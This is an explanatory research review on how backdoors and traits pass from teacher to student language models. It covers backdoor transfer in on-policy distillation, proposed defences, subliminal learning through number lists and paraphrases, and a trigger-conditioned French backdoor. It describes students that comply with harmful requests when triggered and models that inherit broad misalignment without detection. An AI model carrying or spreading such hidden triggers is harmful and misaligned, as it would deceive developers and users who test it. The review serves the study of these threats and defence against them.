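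The paper's main result is an attack success rate of up to 70% at a poisoning rate of 3%. The 3B student reached 66.1% after eight passes and 73.2% after twelve. Transferring the backdoor took more triggered prompts when the student was smaller than the teacher and therefore came from a different base model.

Before distillation, the 3B student complied with 32.5% of triggered requests and 33.0% of clean ones, so the trigger had no effect on it. Distillation made all the students much safer on clean requests, so a developer who tested only those requests would conclude that the training had worked.

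The values for individual runs are unstable. With 50 triggered prompts, the 7B student's success rate went from 48.3% to 33.7% to 82.7% over three consecutive passes. The students' harmful answers may also be less useful than the rates suggest. In both published examples, the student treats the trigger as an acronym, invents a meaning for the letters and builds a mostly nonsensical plan around it. Luo and colleagues did not test other odd words, so it is unclear how specific the students' response is to the trigger.

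### The backdoor appears late

Students acquired the backdoor from very few triggered prompts when they made more passes through the same data. With only 10 triggered prompts, the 3B student of the 3B teacher complied with 2.4% of triggered requests after 8 passes, 44.7% after 12 and about 67% after 16. The 7B student of the 7B teacher reached 27% after 16 passes. On every pass, the student wrote new answers to the same prompts and received new scores.

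Luo and colleagues attribute the delay to the student's likely tokens rarely including the ones the teacher prefers. To check this, they measured how often the 3B student's top choice matched the teacher's when both continued the teacher's answers to triggered prompts. With 10 triggered prompts, agreement rose slowly for eight passes while the success rate hardly moved, and then both rose quickly. This fits the explanation, but the student was also learning to imitate the teacher in general, which could account for some of the early rise in agreement.

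The safety improvement came much sooner than the backdoor. After four passes, the 3B student complied with about 2% of clean requests, down from 33.0%, in every run with up to 50 triggered prompts. Its compliance with triggered requests had also fallen to about 2% in the runs with 10 and 30 triggered prompts, but was already 16.0% in the run with 50. The student apparently learned to refuse in general first and to comply with triggered requests later. Stopping training once clean-prompt safety had levelled off would have avoided most of the backdoor in the runs with 10 and 30 triggered prompts.

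### Slower transfer with clipped scores

Luo and colleagues found that the backdoor usually appeared earlier with top-k scoring than with sampled-token scoring. They also propose a defence, called Lazy Defense, that uses sampled-token scoring and limits each score to a fixed range:

$$\tilde{r}_n = \min(\max(r_n, -\tau), \tau)$$

With $\tau = 1$, for example, the score of +4.5 for "Sure" would become +1. Clipping applies to every prompt, so the developer doesn't have to know which ones contain a trigger. The table compares attack success rates at the same point in training.

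| Teacher and student | Triggered prompts | Passes | Top-k | Sampled token | Clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B to 3B | 10 | 12 | 44.7% | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| 3B to 3B | 30 | 12 | 73.2% | 67.2% | 47.7% |
| 3B to 3B | 50 | 12 | 67.0% | 70.3% | 69.5% |
| 3B to 1.5B | 50 | 12 | 91.3% | 18.6% | 1.0% |
| 3B to 1.5B | 50 | 16 | 96.1% | 80.4% | 20.2% |
| 7B to 7B | 50 | 8 | 82.7% | 6.0% | 7.2% |

Clipping delays the backdoor but does not reliably prevent it. It made no difference in the third row, and in the fifth the backdoor rate was still rising when training ended. Much of the benefit in the first and last rows came from switching to sampled-token scoring. Clipped students became about as safe on clean requests as unclipped students. Clipping might also slow the learning of other skills, but the paper reports no scores for them.

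It is unclear why top-k scoring is faster. Scoring more candidates can't be the whole reason, because in one comparison the success rate after ten passes was about 85% with $k = 4$ and 70% with $k = 16$. Luo and colleagues also show that leaving out the rest of the vocabulary biases the update, whereas sampled-token scoring gives the correct update on average. They did not test whether this bias helps the backdoor.

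### Stronger transfer than from the teacher's text

Fu and colleagues tested four teacher-student pairs from the Llama and Qwen families, the largest with a 32-billion-parameter teacher and an 8-billion-parameter student. Each student trained for one pass through about 9,600 prompts, using the teacher's probabilities for the full vocabulary. When about 48 of the prompts (0.5%) contained the trigger, the attack succeeded 31.7% to 71.7% of the time, depending on the pair.

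When 2% of prompts contained the trigger, the highest success rate was 89.2%, for a Llama student that shared its teacher's base model. Its false trigger rate, the share of clean requests it complied with, was 15.8%. With the same share of triggered prompts, text and logit distillation gave success rates of 56.7% and 61.7%. The on-policy student's false trigger rate varied by about 14 points between runs, but the gap between its success rate and false trigger rate was still the largest, at 73 points compared with 50 for text distillation and 53 for logit distillation.

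The reverse KL loss does not explain the difference. When Fu and colleagues applied the same loss to fixed answers written by the teacher, the student complied with 53.3% of triggered requests and 16.7% of clean ones. This method and on-policy distillation give the student the same information at the first token of an answer, because there are no earlier answer tokens to differ. The advantage must therefore begin later in the answer, where the teacher scores the on-policy student's own refusals.

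The backdoor still passed at similar rates when harmful answers were removed before the teacher scored them, so transfer does not require the student to write a harmful answer by chance and have the teacher reward it. The student can learn from its refusals alone because the teacher gives their opening words low probabilities, and full-vocabulary scoring also shows which words the teacher rates as more likely.

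The students also inherited other planted behaviours. When 2% of prompts contained the trigger, a backdoor that reversed the label on positive reviews worked more than 90% of the time in all four students, and one that made the model write like a pirate worked 69% to 77% of the time. Pirate speech is mostly English, so the student should assign its words a higher probability than Spanish ones.

### Removing the probability gap

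Fu and colleagues also changed the teacher's scores to find out which part of them carried the backdoor. In one test, they averaged the teacher's log-probabilities over each triggered prompt and its clean counterpart and used the average for both, so the scores no longer differed between the two prompts. The gap between the student's success rate and false trigger rate then fell to nearly zero.

In a second test, they kept the size of the difference but swapped its direction for half of the pairs. This narrowed the gap and in some cases reversed it. Both results are largely expected, since the changes remove or scramble the teacher's backdoor. But they show that the trigger word and the student's own answers could not create the behaviour without a consistent signal from the teacher.

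Their defence, Difference Gated Distillation, uses the same comparison. Before training, the developer looks for uncommon words in each prompt and has a language model replace them with synonyms. The student answers the original prompt, and the teacher scores the answer twice, once with each version of the prompt. If the two sets of probabilities at a position differ by more than a threshold, the student learns from the scores for the rewritten prompt.

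The table shows results for the Llama student with 2% triggered prompts. IFEval measures how well a model follows instructions.

| Threshold | Harmful, triggered | Harmful, clean | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 89.2% | 15.8% | – | – |
| 0.02 | 40.0% | 9.2% | 78.1% | 64.3% |
| 0.01 | 31.7% | 5.8% | 75.0% | 62.8% |
| 0.005 | 24.2% | 8.3% | 73.1% | 61.7% |
| 0.0025 | 15.0% | 5.0% | 71.3% | 59.8% |
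| 0 | 6.7% | 4.2% | 55.7% | 53.2% |

Fu and colleagues recommend a threshold of 0.0025, which removes most of the backdoor but lowers the IFEval score by about 7 points compared with the loosest setting. ONION, an older defence, left a similar gap between triggered and clean requests (9 points, against 10), but the student trained with it complied with 21.7% of clean requests.

This test favoured the defence, because the trigger was a single uncommon word that a synonym could disable. The defence does not change common words, so it would probably miss De Muri and colleagues' composite trigger.

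### No triggered prompts at all

Neither study reports what happens when the distillation data contains no triggered prompts. The lowest share of triggered prompts Luo and colleagues tested was 1%, or 10 prompts. Fu and colleagues list 0% among their settings but give no result for it in the text. It is therefore unknown whether on-policy distillation on clean prompts alone can pass on a backdoor.

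Some of Luo and colleagues' runs come close to testing whether clean prompts alone can transfer the backdoor. The 1.5B student of the 3B teacher trained for 16 passes over 1,000 clean prompts and 10 triggered ones, after which it complied with 0.4% of triggered requests and 0.6% of clean ones. If the clean prompts had transferred the backdoor, it should have appeared here. However, this student and its teacher came from different base models. In pairs with the same base model, the backdoor did appear after enough passes. The 10 triggered prompts are the likely cause, but not the only possible one.

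Other traits can pass on-policy without prompts designed to bring them out. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, distilled Llama teachers that gave harmful advice into clean copies of the same model, using ordinary prompts and sampled-token scoring. The students' rate of harmful answers rose from 6.7% to 67.2%, or to 24.5% when the prompts were mathematics problems. In a similar test with a Qwen model, removing harmful student answers before each update made no difference. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), about 5,000 student-written samples were enough to pass on a teacher's preference for an animal, again between models with the same base. But these teachers had their traits all the time, so the traits could affect their scores on ordinary prompts, whereas a well-hidden backdoor affects those scores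 much less.

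## Subliminal learning: traits that pass through unrelated data

Always-on traits, like the harmful advice and animal preferences that passed on-policy, can also pass through text the teacher wrote, even when the text has no visible connection to them. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) called this subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a 2025 preprint published in *Nature* in April 2026. Other researchers have since proposed several explanations for it and disagree about when it happens.

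### The owl experiment

Cloud and colleagues used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, as both teacher and student. They gave the teacher a system prompt (instructions a model reads before a conversation) saying that it loved owls and thought about them all the time. Then they asked it to continue short lists of random numbers and threw away any answer that contained anything other than numbers in the requested format.

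They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists, without the system prompt, and asked it questions such as "Name your favorite animal using only one word." It named owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning.

A second student, trained on numbers from a teacher with no owl prompt, serves as a control because training on numbers can by itself change a model's favourite animal. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning on data from a teacher with no planted preference also shifted how often models named an animal, and that a student's preference could rise and fall sharply during training.

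Cloud and colleagues also tested a more worrying trait, broad misalignment. They fine-tuned teachers to give harmful or hostile answers to all sorts of questions, then had these teachers write number lists. Students trained on the lists became misaligned too, even though the researchers had first removed numbers with bad associations. The same happened when the teacher wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems (its "chain of thought") and the student trained on a filtered set of these solutions. This second setup is closer to ordinary practice, since many developers train small models on a large model's reasoning.

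The effect mostly failed when the teacher and student had different base models. This suggests that the lists contain small irregularities that push a model towards owls only if its weights are nearly the same as the teacher's. A code for "owl" that any model could learn should have worked whatever the student's base model.

### How well it reproduces

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the number experiment with ten animals and confirmed the general result on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Each student trained on 10,000 filtered answers. The effect was stronger with politicians. After training on numbers from a teacher told to love Donald Trump, the Qwen student named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student.

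The effect also varied a great deal by model, animal and type of data. It was weaker in a Gemma model and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral. For dogs, elephants and tigers, the Qwen student named the animal less often than the control did. Chess moves also passed on preferences, though less strongly than numbers.

Lists of one-digit numbers passed on preferences more strongly than lists of three-digit numbers, even though they should have less room for a hidden signal. Van der Weijden and colleagues suggest that the signal is more concentrated when the teacher has fewer numbers to choose from. They also trained a simple classifier to tell the lists of a teacher that prefers pandas from those of a control. It scored 0.53, where guessing scores 0.50, so no particular number reveals the preference.

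Counting one-word answers can understate the effect. After the Qwen student was trained on animal data, only about half of its answers named a single animal as asked, down from 99%. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal, but mentioned the teacher's animal when given everyday requests, such as writing a short story.

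### Why shared weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains the role of the shared base model. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher takes one small training step on some loss. If the student then takes one small step towards the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, it does not move away from the teacher as measured by that loss.

The core of the argument is short, and Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, set it out for a small change in the weights. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights and $L_T$ the teacher's loss. The teacher's step is

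$$\Delta\theta_T = -\eta_T \nabla L_T(\theta_0),$$

where $\eta_T$ is a small positive step size and $\nabla L_T$ is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Now pick any inputs, such as number lists, and let $J$ be the matrix that gives the effect of each weight on each output for those inputs. The teacher's outputs have changed by about $J\Delta\theta_T$. A student that reduces the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's takes the step

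$$\Delta\theta_S = \eta_S J^\top J \Delta\theta_T.$$

Multiplying the two steps together gives

$$\Delta\theta_T \cdot \Delta\theta_S = \eta_S \lVert J\Delta\theta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's. And because the teacher's step went straight down its own loss, the student's step changes that loss by about

$$\nabla L_T(\theta_0) \cdot \Delta\theta_S = -\frac{\eta_S}{\eta_T} \lVert J\Delta\theta_T \rVert^2 \le 0.$$

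For example, suppose a model has two weights, and training the teacher to prefer owls raised them by 0.02 and 0.01. Suppose also that one output used in writing numbers rises by 3 for each unit of the first weight and falls by 1 for each unit of the second. The teacher's output has risen by 0.06 − 0.01 = 0.05. To match it, the student moves its weights in proportion to 3 and −1. Its second weight moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but the dot product of the two steps is still positive, because it is proportional to 3 × 0.02 − 1 × 0.01 = 0.05. Copying an output unrelated to owls has therefore made the student slightly more like the owl teacher.

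If the student had started with different weights from the teacher, their outputs would differ for many reasons besides the teacher's preference for owls. The student's training step would mostly reflect those other differences, and the argument would not guarantee the step's direction.

Real training breaks most of the theorem's assumptions.

| Assumption | In practice |
|---|---|
| Teacher and student start with identical weights | True if the student starts from the teacher's base model, impossible if the two differ in size |
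| The teacher is one small step from the start | Fine-tuned teachers take many steps, and the owl teacher took none, because a system prompt doesn't change the weights |
| The student takes one small step of plain gradient descent | Students take many steps, usually with an optimiser that rescales each weight's update |
| The student matches the teacher's outputs directly | True of logit distillation, while sampled text matches them only on average, and filtering disturbs the average |

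The theorem also does not specify how far the student moves. If the teacher's parameter change has no first-order effect on its outputs for the chosen inputs, $J\Delta\theta_T$ is zero and so is the student's step.

Zhang and Chen tested something close to this case in image classifiers. They trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals while still reading handwritten digits correctly, then trained a student from the same starting weights to match only the teacher's outputs for digits. In a small, fully connected network, the student made the clothing error about 41% as often as its teacher. In convolutional networks, the standard type for images, almost none of the error transferred. Sharing starting weights therefore does not ensure that every change in the teacher is visible in every kind of output.

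### From one step to many

In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested whether the theorem's mechanism persists through a whole training run. They used Cloud and colleagues' small digit classifier, which has one output for each of the ten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to read digits with the first ten outputs. The student started from the same random weights as the teacher and learned to match only the teacher's three extra outputs, on images of random noise.

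The student then classified 55% of real digits correctly on average over 100 runs, although chance is 10% and it had never trained on a digit. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the student's update with the update that would have most improved its digit reading. The two were nearly unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. But the similarity was positive on 78% of steps, and the small gains added up. When the researchers removed the part of each update that helped with digits, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the three extra outputs as well as before.

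*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives conditions that make this transfer stronger. Matching more of the meaningless outputs helps because each one carries information about another aspect of how the teacher's internal layers have changed. Random noise works better than ordinary images because it activates the whole network, including the parts that process digits. Like the original theorem, the paper's guarantee is strict only for a single training step. Over many steps, part of the push towards the teacher's task remains, but the two models diverge and other terms can interfere.

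All of this concerns small classifiers and teachers whose weights have changed. A language model given an owl prompt keeps its original weights, so the theorem alone does not explain the owl experiment.

### A few tokens in the data

In an early proposal, *Token Entanglement in Subliminal Learning*, Zur, Ying and colleagues (2025) argued that a model's output layer links some unrelated tokens, so that making "owl" more likely also makes, for instance, "087" more likely. A teacher that prefers owls would then produce "087" more often, and a student trained on "087" would produce "owl" more often.

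Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (ICLR 2026), found that preferences still passed to the student after they removed the entangled tokens from the data. They proposed instead that the signal is in divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different preferences would write different next tokens. If an owl teacher and a cat teacher continued the same list, they would choose the same digit at most positions, which gives no information about the animal in the prompt. At a few positions, the owl teacher would write 4 and the cat teacher would write 7.

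They tested this by leaving the divergence tokens out of the student's loss, which removed the effect, according to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026). This is good evidence about which tokens carry the signal, but it doesn't explain why learning to write 4 instead of 7 at certain positions should change a model's favourite animal.

### One direction inside the model

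In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation for that second step. A language model represents its input as long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a fixed vector that can change what the model writes when added to its activations. Blank and colleagues argue that the owl prompt acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector because adding one is an effective way to reproduce the numbers the teacher wrote.

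The teacher's vector was the average difference between a model's activations with the trait prompt and with a neutral one. The student's vector was the average change in its activations from fine-tuning. The two vectors became closely aligned as training went on, but the similarity was only about 0.1 for a student trained on a neutral teacher's numbers.

Four interventions tested whether the vectors cause the effect:

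- They removed the teacher's vector from its activations while it wrote the lists, leaving the trait prompt in place. Students trained on those lists acquired almost none of the preference.
- They took away the prompt and steered the teacher with the vector instead. Students did acquire the preference.
- They added the student's vector to the original model, which then named the animal much more often without any fine-tuning.
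- They reset the trained student's activations along its vector to the original model's values. This removed more than half of the trait.

The first two results are strong because they show that the vector accounts for nearly all of the signal in the data. The last result leaves open the possibility that something else in the student may also contribute, and Blank and colleagues acknowledge that the vector does not explain the whole effect.

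Their account helps explain why students fail to learn some preferences. Across 16 animals, the preferences that Qwen students acquired were mostly those that steering could produce in the original model (correlation 0.75). Steering never made the original model name raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students did not learn those preferences either. The account also fits the failure of traits to transfer between different base models. A vector extracted from OLMo, an open model from another developer, made OLMo better at predicting its own trait-influenced number lists but worse at predicting Qwen's.

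Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, dispute part of this. They trained Gemma and Llama students on numbers from two kinds of teacher, one steered with a vector and one given a system prompt. The steered teacher's student had a clear copy of the vector at the layer where they had applied it to the teacher. The prompted teacher's student did not, although its preference was about as strong or stronger.

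The disagreement may come partly from how the two papers computed their vectors. Blank and colleagues computed theirs from the effect of the trait prompt. Hadley and Gultepe took theirs from requests such as "Tell me about cats", and a prompt about loving cats may shift the activations in a different direction. However, Hadley and Gultepe also failed to train a steering vector directly on the prompted teacher's numbers, and the choice of comparison vector cannot explain that failure.

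Hadley and Gultepe think the link between animals and numbers is an accident of the model's weights. If the link were meaningful, a teacher that prefers cats might write more nines because cats have nine lives. To distinguish the two kinds of link, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should blur meaningful links and create more accidental ones. With the noise, preferences passed 1.9 times as strongly in Gemma and 1.3 times as strongly in Llama, which supports their view.

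### The dispute over LoRA

Most of these experiments trained the student with LoRA, whose small addition to the original weights $W_0$ has a specific form:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are small matrices, $\alpha$ sets the size of the change, and $r$ is the rank, the maximum number of independent directions in which the weights can change. Full fine-tuning has no such limit.

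Nief and colleagues varied the LoRA rank and found that preferences passed best at intermediate values, rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles. Transfer weakened at lower and higher ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. They concluded that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA and an unreliable way for traits to pass between models.

Feng and colleagues found a different pattern after tuning the learning rate, the size of each training step, separately for every rank. The best learning rate depends on the rank, so using one rate for all of them can understate transfer at some ranks. With separate tuning, the peak at middle ranks disappeared and transfer fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. They report each rank's result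 at the learning rate that produced the most transfer, so these figures show how strong the effect can be rather than what a typical developer would get.

They also showed that LoRA isn't essential. A rank-256 student barely acquired the preference from 10,000 lists, but with a penalty on large weight changes, it acquired the preference about as strongly as a rank-8 student. Training on more lists had a similar effect, as long as they were new rather than repeated. With enough lists, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference, though it needed orders of magnitude more than a rank-2 student did.

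These conditions all make it harder for the student to fit the lists one by one. Feng and colleagues suggest that the student then has to find a simpler change that fits them all, and that a general fondness for cats is such a change. This is still a hypothesis, but it explains more of the results than the LoRA account does. It also implies that full fine-tuning offers less protection than Nief and colleagues' results suggest, especially with a large dataset.

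### Where the explanations meet

The three explanations could all be true, since they are partly about different things. The divergence token explanation is about where the signal is in the data, the steering vector explanation is about what the student learns from it, and the LoRA explanation is about which training methods let the student learn it.

Some findings fit together. Nief and colleagues broke down LoRA's change to the weights and found that, at ranks below 64, the strongest component alone reproduced most of the effect. This is roughly what we would expect if the student learns one main direction. They also traced the effect to the network's early layers, as did Schrodi and colleagues. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) found that students with high-rank LoRA acquired preferences more strongly when training changed only the first half of the layers, for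 all five traits tested.

The direct conflicts are about training methods. Blank and colleagues found no transfer with plain gradient descent, and argue that an optimiser such as Adam is necessary because it stops a few weights with very large gradients from drowning out the signal. But Nief and colleagues did get transfer with plain gradient descent, as did Feng and colleagues with more data. Results for Llama 3.1 also conflict. Nief and colleagues saw no effect, whereas Hadley and Gultepe's students named the teacher's animal almost 100% of the time. Hadley and Gultepe had searched for the best training settings for that model and used three times as many lists. Failing to find subliminal learning under one set of training settings is therefore weak evidence that a model is immune.

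### Faithful paraphrases

Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tested ordinary sentences with a fixed meaning, since number lists are unusual training data. They prompted GPT-4.1 nano to love a certain animal and asked it to paraphrase 1,000 sentences about other subjects, such as how microscopes work. A second model scored how faithful each paraphrase was, and the researchers dropped any that scored 0.95 or less out of 1 or contained words related to the animal. They then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

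These students named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of a teacher without the prompt did, and eagles 11.1 points more often. Mentions of elephants and wolves rose by only 2 to 3 points, and the 3.6-point rise for owls could have been chance.

Next, the teacher that preferred dolphins paraphrased sentences that insulted them, for example by calling them vicious bullies. Training on these paraphrases still raised the student's preference for dolphins by 18.1 points. A neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults barely changed the preference (34.4%, against 31.8% before training), so exposure to text about dolphins does not explain the increase. A check of the accepted paraphrases from the biased teacher found that only about 0.3% softened the insults.

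The preference therefore passed through word choice rather than content. Someone who read the training data would conclude, if anything, that the student would learn to dislike dolphins.

Teacher and student were again the same model. However, Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues (2025), in the blog post *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, passed preferences between different base models using filtered answers to Alpaca's instructions. According to Feng and colleagues, later work found that people and language models could often spot subtle traces of the preference remaining in this data. Those students may therefore have learned the preference from the content of the text. With number lists, Feng and colleagues found weak transfer across base models.

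### Sensitivity to the prompt

A teacher's always-on preference does not always become always-on in the student. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen students on numbers generated by a teacher that preferred wolves, using one of three system prompts: Qwen's default, which identifies the model as Qwen; a version that identifies it as ChatGPT; or an empty prompt. They then asked the students about favourite animals under each of the three prompts. The table shows how often the students mentioned wolves, at LoRA rank 32.

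| Prompt in training | Tested as Qwen | Tested as ChatGPT | Tested with no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 19.9% | 12.9% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 95.7% | 13.0% |
| None | 2.3% | 18.8% | 16.0% |

The preference was strong only when a student had the same named identity in training and in the test. The 19.9% in the first row is probably due to the ChatGPT prompt making the model mention wolves more often whatever it trained on, rather than to partial transfer. The student trained with no prompt scored almost the same under the ChatGPT prompt.

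Nief and colleagues also switched LoRA's changes on and off for individual words. Most of the preference remained when the changes were active only while the model read the word "Qwen" in its system prompt, but very little remained when they were active for everything except that word. The student seems to have tied the preference to a word that appeared in every training example, although nobody had planted such a condition in the teacher.

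A test under one system prompt can therefore miss a preference that appears under another. This dependence on the system prompt also makes the channel hard for an attacker to rely on, because the developer chooses the prompt.

### Spillover to related traits

The student may also acquire a trait somewhat different from the teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) tracked 30 possible answers instead of one, measuring how much the log-probability of each rose in each teacher's student. One teacher was told that its favourite colour was emerald, and its student's probability of "green" rose by a larger factor than that of "emerald".

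In 75.3% of 900 tests, covering several models and kinds of data, at least one other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait. The teacher's trait came first in the other 24.7%, compared with the 3.3% expected by chance with 30 candidates. The gains were largest among related answers, such as colours of a similar hue or cities in the same region. Early in training, a student moved towards a group of similar traits, and it became more specific later.

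These groups are hard to reconcile with the idea that the numbers depend only on accidents of the weights. Hadley and Gultepe expect no particular resemblance between a tiger teacher's lists and a lion teacher's. Zhao and Zhong found that when two traits shifted the teacher's number probabilities in similar ways, training a student on one tended to raise the other as well, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.72. Both could be right if the link from activations to numbers is arbitrary but smooth. Prompts about tigers and lions would then put the model in similar internal states and so lead to similar numbers, even if those numbers have no apparent connection to big cats.

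Zhao and Zhong found that the best predictor of spillover was a form of steering. They took the shift that each trait prompt caused in the teacher's activations, added it to the untrained student's activations, and recorded which answers became more likely. These tended to be the same answers that became more likely after the student was trained on the teacher's data, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.81. This supports Blank and colleagues' account for prompted teachers, the case in which Hadley and Gultepe dispute it.

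A transferred preference can also affect generated images. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used only number lists to pass preferences between models that handle both text and images. An image generator drew the student's favourite animal more often when the student interpreted its text prompts than when the original model did.

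## Whether subliminal learning can carry a trigger

A teacher's preference for owls affects it the whole time it writes number lists, but a well-hidden backdoor should have no visible effect on the lists, because they do not contain the trigger. To inherit the backdoor, a student has to learn both a behaviour and the condition for it from data in which neither appears.

A trigger's condition is harder to transfer than the behavior it controls. A student can become slightly more likely to answer in French by learning one general tendency that applies to every prompt. To answer in French only when it sees a female name, it must also learn to suppress that tendency on all other prompts. Training on number lists could plausibly pass on the tendency without the condition.

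### What the shared-base theorem allows

The theorem about shared starting weights also covers backdoored teachers, because it holds for any loss the teacher trained on. It guarantees only that a student's first small step does not increase that loss. A backdoored teacher's loss is an average over triggered and clean prompts, and a student can lower this average without learning to behave differently when the trigger is present.

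Suppose, with invented numbers, that the teacher's training data has one triggered prompt with a French answer for every ten clean prompts with English answers. Before training, the teacher starts any answer in French with probability 0.001. Its loss for choosing the right language is −ln 0.001, or about 6.9, on the triggered prompt and −ln 0.999, or about 0.001, on each clean one. If the probability of French rises to 0.01 on every prompt, the loss on the triggered prompt falls by about 2.3 and the combined loss on the ten clean prompts rises by about 0.09. The total loss falls by about 2.2, although the teacher has learned nothing about the trigger.

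The theorem is therefore compatible with a student that inherits the whole backdoor and with one that only becomes slightly more likely to answer in French. It is also compatible with no transfer, if the backdoor does not affect the outputs the student is trained on.

Zhang and Chen proposed a way to measure how much of a hidden behaviour shows in the outputs a student trains on. They start with the teacher's weight change $\Delta\theta_T$ and work out the part of it that a student could reconstruct from those outputs:

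$$\Delta\theta_{\text{vis}} = J^\top (JJ^\top + \lambda I)^{-1} J\,\Delta\theta_T$$

As before, $J$ gives the effect of each weight on each output, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. They then compare the visible part with the full change along $g$, the direction in weight space that most affects the hidden behaviour:

$$\chi = \frac{g \cdot \Delta\theta_{\text{vis}}}{g \cdot \Delta\theta_T}$$

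The outputs reveal almost nothing about the hidden behaviour when $\chi$ is near zero and almost all of it when $\chi$ is near one.

In the image classifiers, the hidden behaviour was confusing trousers with sandals, and the student saw only the teacher's outputs for digits. For the small fully connected network, $\chi$ was only about 0.11, yet the student made the clothing error about 41% as often as its teacher. For the convolutional networks, almost none of the error transferred, and $\chi$ was effectively zero. $\chi$ is therefore more useful for ranking networks than for predicting how much of the behaviour will transfer. Widening the fully connected network lowered both $\chi$ and the transfer, perhaps because a larger network can keep its tasks more separate. Language models may not follow the same pattern.

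### A French backdoor in number lists

Dubiński and colleagues tried to use number lists to pass on their French backdoor, which a female name triggers. They trained three teachers separately, each starting from Qwen3.5-9B, and gave each teacher 200,000 prompts containing three to nine numbers and a request for up to ten more. The prompts contained no names or questions.

The researchers then selected the answers most characteristic of the teacher. They dropped those that the original model would have written identically, and from the rest they kept the half whose probability under the teacher most exceeded their probability under the original model. This left about 90,000 examples per teacher. A developer who wanted a useful student would have no reason to select data this way, and the paper does not compare transfer with and without the selection.

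The students were fresh copies of Qwen3.5-9B trained by logit distillation, but at each position they matched the teacher's probabilities only for the 29 tokens that occur in valid number lists. In ordinary logit distillation, the training targets might include the teacher's excessively high probability for "La" at the start of an answer. These students' targets excluded it because French words were not among the 29 tokens, so whatever the students learned about French came from the relative probabilities of tokens used to write numbers.

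Each student then answered 400 new questions in each of seven conditions. One condition had no name in the prompt. The other six used either female or male names, which were names from the teacher's training data, new names, or names introduced by a sentence with new wording. The table shows how often the students answered in French at the end of training.

| | Female names from the teacher's training | New female names | New wording, female names | Male names or no name |
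|---|---|---|---|---|
| First student | 15.0% | 11.8% | 10.2% | 0.0% |
| Second student | 16.8% | 12.2% | 13.5% | 0.0% |
| Third student | 38.8% | 36.8% | 28.2% | 0.0% |
| Average | 23.5% | 20.2% | 17.3% | 0.0% |

All three students learned the behaviour together with its condition. None of the 4,800 answers covered by the last column were in French. During training, a language classifier flagged fewer than 0.1% of answers to such prompts, but the researchers read all the flagged answers and found that the classifier was wrong each time.

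The male names make this result much stronger than a comparison with clean prompts alone would, because a student that reacted to any name would have answered the prompts with male names in French too. The harmless two-letter strings in Sumit and colleagues' experiments serve the same purpose. The similar rates for familiar and new female names also show that the students had learned about a category. They could not have memorised a list, because they had never seen any of the names in training.

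### What the French rate misses

The third student answered in French more than twice as often as either of the others, so the average of 23.5% describes none of them well. Each student had its own teacher and its own number lists, and either could explain the difference. In experiments on animal preferences, Nief and colleagues found that changing the random seed used to generate the lists affected the results much more than changing the seed used to train the student.

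The three students look more alike on a finer measure. For each prompt, Dubiński and colleagues subtracted the log-probability of an English answer from that of a French one. They then subtracted the average result for male names from the average for female names. This gap was 35.3, 41.5 and 49.5 for the three teachers, and 10.0, 10.5 and 15.6 for their students. Each student's gap was between 25% and 32% of its teacher's, and the teacher with the largest gap had the student with the largest gap.

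The French rates vary more because the models always wrote their most probable next token. French appears only where it has become more probable than English, so a student can acquire much of the backdoor and still answer every question in English. Some of the paper's other students had a measurable gap but never produced a French answer. A success rate of zero is therefore weak evidence that a student inherited nothing, even when the scoring catches every backdoored answer.

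### Dependence on LoRA

In the main experiment, LoRA changed only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, in both teacher and student. When it also changed the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, the French rate never exceeded 1.0%. Raising the student's LoRA rank from 8 to 32 on the same data did not increase the rate. With rank 1 on all layers in both models, the rate was 3.5%.

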